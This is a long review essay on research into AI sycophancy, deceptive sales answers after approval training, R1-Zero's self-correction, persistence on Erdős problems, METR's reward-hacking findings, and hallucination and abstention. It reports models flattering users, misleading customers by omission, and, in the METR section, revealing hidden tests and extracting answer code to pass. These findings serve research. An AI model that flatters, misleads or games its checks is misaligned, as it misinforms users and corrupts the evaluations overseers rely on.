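In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence from existing comparison data that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. All five AI assistants the researchers tested were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task.

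Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models for a bias towards agreeing with users. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. That is a high rate of rewarding errors, but the corrections scored higher on most questions, which counts against DeVilling's view that training on human approval ignores truth.

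They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers to choose from, the answer they kept was sycophantic more often when the reward favored agreement and less often when it favored correction.

Part of the lean toward agreement may be justified, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether the user's claim deserved agreement in three large collections of human comparisons. In two of them, Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time, excluding ties. That is very close to the 60–40 split in the example, but it includes many cases in which the user was correct. In the third, Community Alignment, the figure was only about 52%.

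The collections differed most over false claims about moral and personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer to such claims more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, they preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2 points. Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public who pick the answer they like better, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study their values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the two settings may lead people to judge in different roles. If so, developers can reduce the lean toward agreement by changing whom they ask and how.

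Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the person most likely to reward a mistake is the one who made it. A user who rates answers to her own question may mark down a correction simply because she thinks she was right. Her prior belief would then be enough to bias the reward, even if she had no wish to be flattered.

### How often models agree when they shouldn't

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, from GPT-4o to early-2026 models such as Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that called for some correction or caution. An AI grader, which matched human judgements about 92% of the time, counted how often each model endorsed the claim or failed to challenge it.

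Sycophancy rates ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. Companies train nearly all such models on some form of approval, so a spread this wide suggests that high rates are avoidable.

Averaged over the models, the rate was also higher when the user didn't seem open to disagreement (34%) than when she did (14%). People with a lot invested in a belief are presumably more likely to sound that way, so models may be least likely to correct the people who most need it.

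Answers to personal questions, such as who is at fault in a family quarrel, are harder to mark because there is no answer key. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used human judgements instead. Across 11 models, the AI answers endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models' answers cleared the poster in 51% of them.

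That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers chose posts on which Reddit voters had already judged the poster to be in the wrong. Those voters can be mistaken, or harsh to strangers. Still, a model that takes the poster's side in half of these disputes is not much use for judging them.

### Where in training the habit begins

If training on approval were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become sycophantic when that training starts. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user objected, whether it echoed a user's opinions, and whether it flattered people who asked for personal advice.

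Most of the sycophancy was there before the models trained on any comparisons. After learning from examples of good answers, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after training on comparisons. That training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

In Tülu 3, agreement with users' opinions did rise. The model sided with the user 72% of the time after learning to predict text, 85% after training on the examples and 92% after training on the comparisons. A neutral score would be 50%. More surprisingly, OLMo 3's largest rise in agreement with opinions, nearly 12 points, came in the final stage, when its developers trained it on correct answers.

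On the maths and medical questions, the finished models scored between 43% and 68% for abandoning correct answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark that supplied this test, found confounding factors in the benchmark's prompt templates, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But the models in the audit also gave way to objections, whether strong or weak.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families and got a partly different result. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, while every version with later training did. Yang and colleagues had found high rates even at the earliest stage. Models at that stage often produce malformed text when asked to hold a conversation, which makes them hard to score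 and may explain some of the disagreement. In both studies, though, models that had learned from examples but not yet from comparisons were already sycophantic.

This is good evidence that training on approval is not the only source of sycophancy, but approval may still have contributed. Larger models that had been trained on approval wrote many of the examples used to train these small ones, so the small models could have learned flattery from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this indirect influence.

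Developers can also train a model to favor agreement by replacing human raters with an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause problems, such as empathy and supportiveness, and asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

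They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under these judges. For all 20 values, the copy whose judge favoured the value inappropriately agreed more often than the copy whose judge favoured its opposite. The average difference was modest (39.9% against 36.9%), and results for 20 randomly chosen values were mixed. An ordinary instruction to be supportive can therefore make a model somewhat more sycophantic, but not every kindly value has this effect.

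### From flattery to indifference

An AI system can please a user in ways other than agreeing with her, just as a shop assistant can please a customer by telling her that the cheapest television has everything she wants.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, put language models in that position. The assistant had information about three products, while the customer could see only their prices and asked about a feature she wanted. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left the matter open. They compared the models before and after training aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. The results for Llama-3-8b were:

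| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before the training, the assistant's claims depended heavily on the information it had. Afterwards, it usually made the same claim whatever the information was. Evaluators became happier with its answers and gave more than 80% of them the top mark.

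Some of the new answers misled customers without making a false claim. One customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the assistant had no information on the screen type of two of the three sets. Llama-2-7b told the customer this before training, but after training it said that these sets "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which is what people buy OLED screens for. Answers that misled customers by selecting or omitting truths became more common after the training, and they did about 80% more damage to customers' purchases than such answers had done before.

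Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. To find out, they designed a "Bullshit Index", named after Frankfurt's idea of speech that is indifferent to truth:

index = 1 − |r|

r is the correlation between how probable the model considers a statement and whether it asserts the statement to the user. They measured the probability by asking the model a separate multiple-choice question and reading how likely it was to choose each option. A speaker who asserts only what she believes has an r near 1 and an index near 0. If her assertions have nothing to do with her beliefs, r is 0 and the index is 1. A consistent liar has an r near −1, so her index is also near 0, because she has to keep track of what she believes to assert the opposite.

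Training on approval raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the facts more than confused about them.

This measurement supports part of DeVilling's argument, but it was made under conditions that make the effect likely. The models were small, the training rewarded immediate satisfaction, and the customer had no way to check the answer. The index treats the model's answer to a multiple-choice question as its belief, although that answer is just another output. The paper also reports indexes above 0.95 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the correlations printed beside them don't match, so those indexes are best set aside.

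### What flattering answers do to people

Flattering answers might do little harm if people discounted them, as they discount a salesman's compliments. Cheng and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had found them at fault, then read an AI answer that either backed them or sided with the readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either flattering or not.

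| Change with the flattering answers, on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

In the real conflicts, nobody had heard the other side, so some of these people may have been right. The researchers also asked only about intentions, immediately after the conversation. But people were randomly assigned to the two chatbots, so those who talked to the flattering one had no better case on average than the others, and they still ended up more sure they were right.

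The flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's view. A flattering chatbot therefore extends the one-sided search that Kunda describes, and because its answers look like an outside opinion, the result also seems objective.

The people who rated answers to the imagined disputes had no personal stake in them, but still preferred the answer that took their character's side. So hiring raters with no stake in a question may not keep the preference for flattery out of training.

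Cheng and colleagues warn that the distortion can reinforce itself. Users want to be in the right, so they prefer answers that support them. Their ratings then help train a model that supports later users, who become surer of themselves and return for more. Researchers have measured most of these steps separately but not the full loop, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the training step is weaker in some models than people assumed. Companies that profit from returning users have little reason to intervene, although even they can find a model too flattering, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

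### Flatterer or self-deceiver

A flatterer praises his boss's plan even though he knows it is bad, while a self-deceiver looks only for the merits of his own plan and sincerely believes it is good. The word "sycophancy" suggests the flatterer. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word has historically meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a human motive.

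The shop assistant resembles a flatterer, though it lacks a flatterer's motive. Its instructions contained the facts, and its answers to separate questions suggest that it could still use them, but they no longer determined what it told the customer.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from an Anthropic fellowship project, describes something closer to self-deception. The researchers gave models questions with two possible answers, where the false answer was easier to justify. When the user supported the false answer without giving a reason, the models reasoned worse and were less likely to mention opposing considerations that made more sense but were harder to think of. The user's opinion had narrowed the models' search for considerations, much as Kunda says a wish does in people. The post cautions that a model might have considered the missing points without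 writing them down, which would be flattery rather than self-deception.

The same behaviour may also have more than one cause. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy. A program given only the model's text could identify the kind 57.8% of the time, but the researchers could separate all three perfectly from activity inside the network. A transcript alone may therefore not show which kind of failure has occurred.

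On present evidence, whether a sycophantic model is concealing the truth seems to depend on the task. When the model has the relevant fact in front of it, as the shop assistant did, sycophancy looks like flattery. But if the model has to work out the answer, sycophancy can keep it from reaching the truth in the first place.

As with assigned identities, a user may get a better answer by leaving out what she hopes to hear, but memory features make this less effective. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before her question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

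## Training on correct answers and the growth of self-correction and persistence

When a model is trained on correct answers, there is no human rater for it to flatter. The best-documented example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released with the better-known R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero almost entirely for being right, so it is a fairly clean test of whether a system with no personal stake can learn habits such as checking its own work.

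### Eight attempts at one problem

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the peer-reviewed account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They began with a model that had only learned to predict text. They skipped the usual stage of training on well-made examples because they suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. In the prompt, they asked only for some reasoning followed by an answer.

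For each question, the model writes several attempts and a program marks each one. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push depends on a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

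| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when few of the attempts at a question succeed. If all eight attempts fail, none of them beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

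In the real training, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. It earned rewards only for correct answers and for using the required format. The developers also applied a very small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which they replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* why such a small penalty is safer here than in training on human approval. A reward model, which predicts that approval, is accurate only for text similar to its training data, whereas a program that checks a sum stays accurate however strange the reasoning becomes.

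The program checks only the final answer, though. An attempt that reaches the right number through a bad argument receives the full reward, much as Zagzebski's judge sentenced the right man by luck. Over millions of attempts, luck should matter less, because sound methods succeed more often than unsound ones.

### Rechecking that nobody rewarded

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. The reasoning also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches.

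In one example, the model was solving an equation with one square root inside another. It squared both sides twice and reached an unwieldy fourth-degree equation. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues describe a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" at about this stage of training.

Nobody had rewarded the model specifically for saying "wait" or rechecking, but the advantage applies to the whole attempt, including any recheck. Suppose the model rechecks its work in half of its attempts at a type of problem, and gets 40% of those right but only 10% of the rest. Its overall success rate is then 25%, as in the example above. An attempt with a recheck has an average advantage of (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +0.35, while an attempt without one averages about −0.35. Training therefore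 makes rechecking more common. If rechecking made no difference to accuracy, both averages would be zero and training would not tend to make it more common.

Rechecking is therefore more closely connected to truth than an apology learned from raters is. On the account of function that Routledge applied to chatbots, if rechecking spread because it led to right answers, then its function is to get right answers, even though the model gained nothing from doing so.

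### Where the habits came from

R1-Zero may not have discovered these habits, however. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 competition mathematics questions and found that it already produced a fair amount of self-correction. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it inserted an "awkward silence" and then wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It had presumably learned to do this from text in which people correct themselves.

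Liu and colleagues also examined R1-Zero's own answers to these questions. It reflected on its work more often than the starting model did, but the answers that included reflection were not necessarily more accurate, so the word "wait" is not a reliable sign of good thinking. Rechecking may still be useful, because a model may recheck mainly when a problem is hard, just as people who see a doctor are on average less healthy than people who don't.

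Their other objection is that the version of the training formula they examined discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It divides each attempt's push by its number of tokens, so a wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.58 gets a push of −0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. When Liu and colleagues removed this flaw and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, its answers still grew longer as it improved, but less wildly, and its wrong answers became much shorter. Some of the added length that had looked like a growing willingness to work was therefore a product of the formula.

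If the habits come from the starting model, some models should benefit from this training far more than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played poorly at first. After the same training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

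The researchers looked for four habits: checking results, abandoning an approach that was failing, breaking a problem into smaller goals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers gave Llama examples of reasoning with these habits before training it on the game. After that training, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

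Llama did just as well when every example ended in a wrong solution, as long as the examples showed the habits. Examples filled with meaningless placeholder text of the same length left it at about 30% to 35%, so extra length was not enough. Because Gandhi and colleagues changed the habits themselves, this is much stronger evidence that rechecking helps than a comparison of answers with and without the word "wait". However, they used small models and a single game in which checking an answer takes only a little arithmetic.

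When the examples contained all four habits, training strengthened checking and abandoning failed approaches but weakened the other two. Later in training, Qwen often stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Counting its written checks would have made it seem less careful, even though it was solving more puzzles.

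Training on correct answers, like training on approval, can amplify a habit only if the model already shows it sometimes. People may have learned to check their work because they had something at stake, and the model may have inherited the habit from their writing. But the model did not need a stake of its own to develop the habit further.

### Finding one's own mistakes

In the Countdown training, the model got feedback from a program that checked whether its final answer was right. Most chatbot users have no such program, so the model has to find its own mistakes. In an early study from 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback, and accuracy often fell. The models changed correct answers to wrong ones at least as often as they fixed mistakes.

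*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fail to correct their own errors because they don't know better. It presented the same error either in the user's message or as part of the model's own answer. Models often corrected the user's error but left their own alone. This "blind spot", roughly the share of errors that a model can correct in someone else's text but misses in its own, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model of mid-2025.

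This looks much like a human failing. People are generally better at finding flaws in an opponent's argument than in their own, and the usual explanation is that they are protecting their pride or their side. If a model with no pride shows the same asymmetry, pride can't be the only possible cause. The asymmetry also weakens Tonetto's argument from the absence of ego.

Models probably fail to correct their own mistakes because of the writing they are trained on. Finished writing seldom contains a mistake followed by its correction, because authors fix their mistakes before they publish. A model trained on such writing learns that the next sentence usually builds on the last one. Tsui found that models that saw few corrections in training rarely produced words such as "but" or "wait" after their own errors, though they did produce them when judging errors from an outside source.

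Adding the word "Wait" after the model's mistaken text reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. This resembles the list of weaknesses that reduced bias in the motorcycle case. In both experiments, the reasoner already had what it needed to do better, and a prompt directed its search without adding a new incentive to be right. But "Wait" is also a hint, since people mostly write it when something is wrong. To show real self-correction, a model would also have to leave its text unchanged when there was no mistake.

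Training like R1-Zero's should reduce the blind spot, because it strengthens rechecking wherever that leads to right answers, but researchers still don't fully understand the problem. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (July 2026) describes several training methods that improve self-correction and observes that none of them explains why producing text should make its errors harder to detect. It also cites work in which repeated self-revision made answers worse, as Huang and colleagues had found three years earlier. Asking a model to recheck its answer is therefore not a dependable substitute for telling it whether the answer was right.

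### Staying with a hard problem

A reasoner that rechecks its work can still give up on a good approach too soon. In January 2025, researchers at Tencent reported that open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, often found a promising approach to a mathematics problem and then dropped it for another, which they called "underthinking". Wrong answers contained more of these switches, and making the models less likely to produce words that signal a switch improved accuracy without further training. The rechecking that Gandhi and colleagues found so useful can therefore lead to too much switching, and a long answer may consist of many short attempts.

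A sharper dispute followed in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles got harder. Past a certain difficulty, they wrote less, although they had room for more, and their accuracy collapsed. The researchers saw this as a limit on the models' ability to reason.

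Critics replied that the test treated sensible stopping as giving up. A tower of n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, and listing them all would have exceeded the models' output limit. Some models described the pattern and said they would stop there. A few of the harder river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models were marked wrong for not solving them. These objections are good, but they undermine the claim about collapse more than the observation that effort fell. A test of whether models give up too easily needs problems that more work could solve and enough room for the models to do that work.

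A trial in September 2026 came closer to this, with much harder problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, picked 68 conjectures he thought were especially interesting and difficult. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports how five models did on them. Each model had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

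A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released that month, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Every unsuccessful attempt ran until it used up its budget.

Part of this apparent persistence came from the software around the model. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how that software kept each attempt going until the model had a verified answer or reached a limit, so the length of an attempt is weak evidence of the model's own persistence. Astra also saw a misleading budget. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the software used an estimate that was too low, and when Astra had spent $300, its display showed about $140 left. Astra may have paced itself differently with the true figure.

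It is more informative that the long hours sometimes paid off. Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets, outside the official trial, and Astra solved three more of the problems:

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Working time of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours |
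| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | 20 hours |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | 41 hours |

An attempt that reaches a valid proof after 84 hours can't have been all false starts. But persistence rarely led to a proof. Most of the other 63 conjectures got between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, and none of those succeeded. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number in such a set can be. He conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n. Astra's answer to problem 74 was also the opposite of what Erdős and his colleagues had suspected.

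The trial accepted a proof or a disproof equally, so the model had nothing to gain by siding with Erdős. A wrong proof would have failed the check, so a model that found no solution could not pass off a plausible argument as one. The design of the test therefore gave the work something close to an accuracy goal.

Others have since made faster progress. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's tracking page for the benchmark, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. In its announcement, Epoch complains that AI companies have disclosed little about how they get their best results. Without knowing how many problems a company tried, or at what cost, nobody can tell how much of such success comes from persistence within an attempt and how much from making many attempts.

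### When effort goes into the score

Epoch took precautions against cheating. A model could, for instance, change the definition of a term to make the conjecture trivially true, or add the conjecture to Lean's axioms. The proof checker therefore compared each submission with a protected copy of the problem and ran in a separate container that the model could not access.

Tests of programming skill are harder to protect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then estimates the length of task that the model would complete half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon.

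When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

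METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though METR notes that task wording can affect the rate.

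Finding and exploiting such a bug takes skill and persistence. A pupil who breaks into the staff room to copy the answer key also works hard and may get a perfect score, but he does it because he wants the grade. The model gets no reward from METR for a high score, so the simplest explanation is that its habit of exploiting bugs came from training. If some of the automatic checks used in training had bugs, an attempt that exploited one would have earned the same reward as an honest solution, and the advantage formula would have made both kinds of attempt more likely.

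Copying the expected answer differs from motivated reasoning because the model need not have misjudged anything. The answer it submits may be true, but the model has learned to find the answer key, which doesn't help a user whose problem doesn't have one. A check for correct answers therefore works as an accuracy goal only as long as being correct is the easiest way to pass it.

### Questions that no program can mark

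R1-Zero had no identifiable personal stake, yet it came to check its work more often and solve harder problems. So a system can behave much like a careful person in some fields without caring about truth. Zagzebski would still not call this a virtue, because nothing suggests that truth motivated the model. Even if virtue doesn't require that motive, the behavior would have to carry over to other subjects to count as one, and most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics and code.

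Those subjects suit the method because they have verifiable answers, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out. Even checking a mathematical proof takes some human judgement. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on ten results OpenAI announced in August, notes that Lean can confirm a proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

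An essay or a piece of advice may have no correct answer to check against, so when DeepSeek turned its method into R1, a model for general use, it had to bring back a reward model trained on preferences. R1's answers were much more appealing than R1-Zero's, but it was barely better at mathematics. On AlpacaEval, an automatic test of which answers a judge prefers, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6, while on the mathematics examination they scored 77.9% and 79.8%.

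DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of R1's training. Guo and colleagues found that with more steps, the model could learn to exploit the reward model, getting high scores without writing better answers. They had refused to use reward models for reasoning problems for the same reason. They say that scaling up this kind of training remains an open challenge for tasks without a reliable check.

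Marchal and colleagues describe a way to extend rewards to fields without automatic checks. Someone writes down what a good answer should contain, and another model marks answers against that list. This helps most when the list covers things that can be true or false, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction. But the marking can only be as good as the list. The grading instructions for "social harmony", for example, rewarded answers that left users' errors alone.

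Developers also cannot assume that care learned in mathematics will carry over to other questions, since OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most during its training on correct answers. The checks in that training could penalize the model for a wrong sum, but not for telling a user that her politics were right. Answers about a business plan are also hard to check, because the market may take years to show whether the plan was sound, while the user rates the answer immediately.

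## Tests of whether models admit what they do not know

If nobody can check an answer for years, the person who asked has to decide now how far to trust it. A good adviser helps by saying how sure he is or admitting that he doesn't know. Researchers test whether language models do the same by comparing the models' stated confidence with how often their answers are correct, and by asking them questions they have no way to answer.

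### How to score a probability

Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and on about 20% of the days when she gives a 20% chance.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone planning a picnic. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards telling wet days from dry ones:

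Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens, or the answer is right, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

DeVilling's imaginary model, which is 70% confident in each trivia answer and right 70% of the time, shows how the score works. If it reports 70% confidence, each right answer scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each wrong one scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 100% confidence, right answers score 0 and wrong ones score 1, for an average of 0.30. Overstating its confidence as 90% or understating it as 50% gives an average of 0.25.

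In general, if the real chance of being right is q and the stated chance is p,

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster's report, and it is zero when p equals q. She therefore does best by reporting the probability she believes.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, without asking how likely the answer is to be right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring helps explain why models still "hallucinate", or confidently state plausible falsehoods. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

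Kalai and colleagues start with the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A person's name doesn't reveal his birthday, so a model can know the date only if it has seen it. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many are missing, much as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to see more new ones. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, they expect a model at the end of this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

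A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". A program that used a list of known answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The rest of the argument is therefore about why later training doesn't teach models to say it.

Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer. Under ordinary marking, guessing earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. If the test deducts 3 points for an error, guessing earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model scores higher by abstaining. The table shows the average score from guessing at other levels of confidence.

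| Confidence | No deduction | Deduct 1 | Deduct 3 | Deduct 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If a test deducts nothing for wrong answers, even a wild guess scores better on average than a blank. To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence t, a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer should deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong one. That is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

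Kalai and his co-authors looked at ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but marking a model's answers doesn't by itself change the model. *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account from OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors work, says that evaluations don't cause hallucinations directly. They contribute indirectly, because developers keep the methods that raise scores. Marking affects a model much more directly in training on correct answers, where the mark is the reward. In the scheme DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, an attempt ending in "I don't know" would earn 0, the same as a wrong answer. If two of eight attempts succeeded,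 training would discourage an honest "I don't know" exactly as strongly as a false answer, and would reinforce a lucky guess.

An older result suggests that later training can damage a model's existing calibration. OpenAI's charts from 2023 show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### Questions that call for no answer

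*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that call for abstention. Some leave out a necessary detail, such as "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight. Others have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training or rest on a false premise. A model could pass by saying that it didn't know, asking for the missing detail or pointing out what was wrong with the question.

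The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Most abstained on nearly all the questions in one small set about unknown facts, but almost never on a set of medical questions with details missing. Model size made hardly any difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Most surprisingly, reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics, which the training was meant to improve. Kirichenko and colleagues found this by comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. When the researchers deleted the facts needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models often invented them and carried on. Giving s1.1 more room to reason made it more accurate on problems that had answers, but on problems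 that had none, it abstained as often as before or less often.

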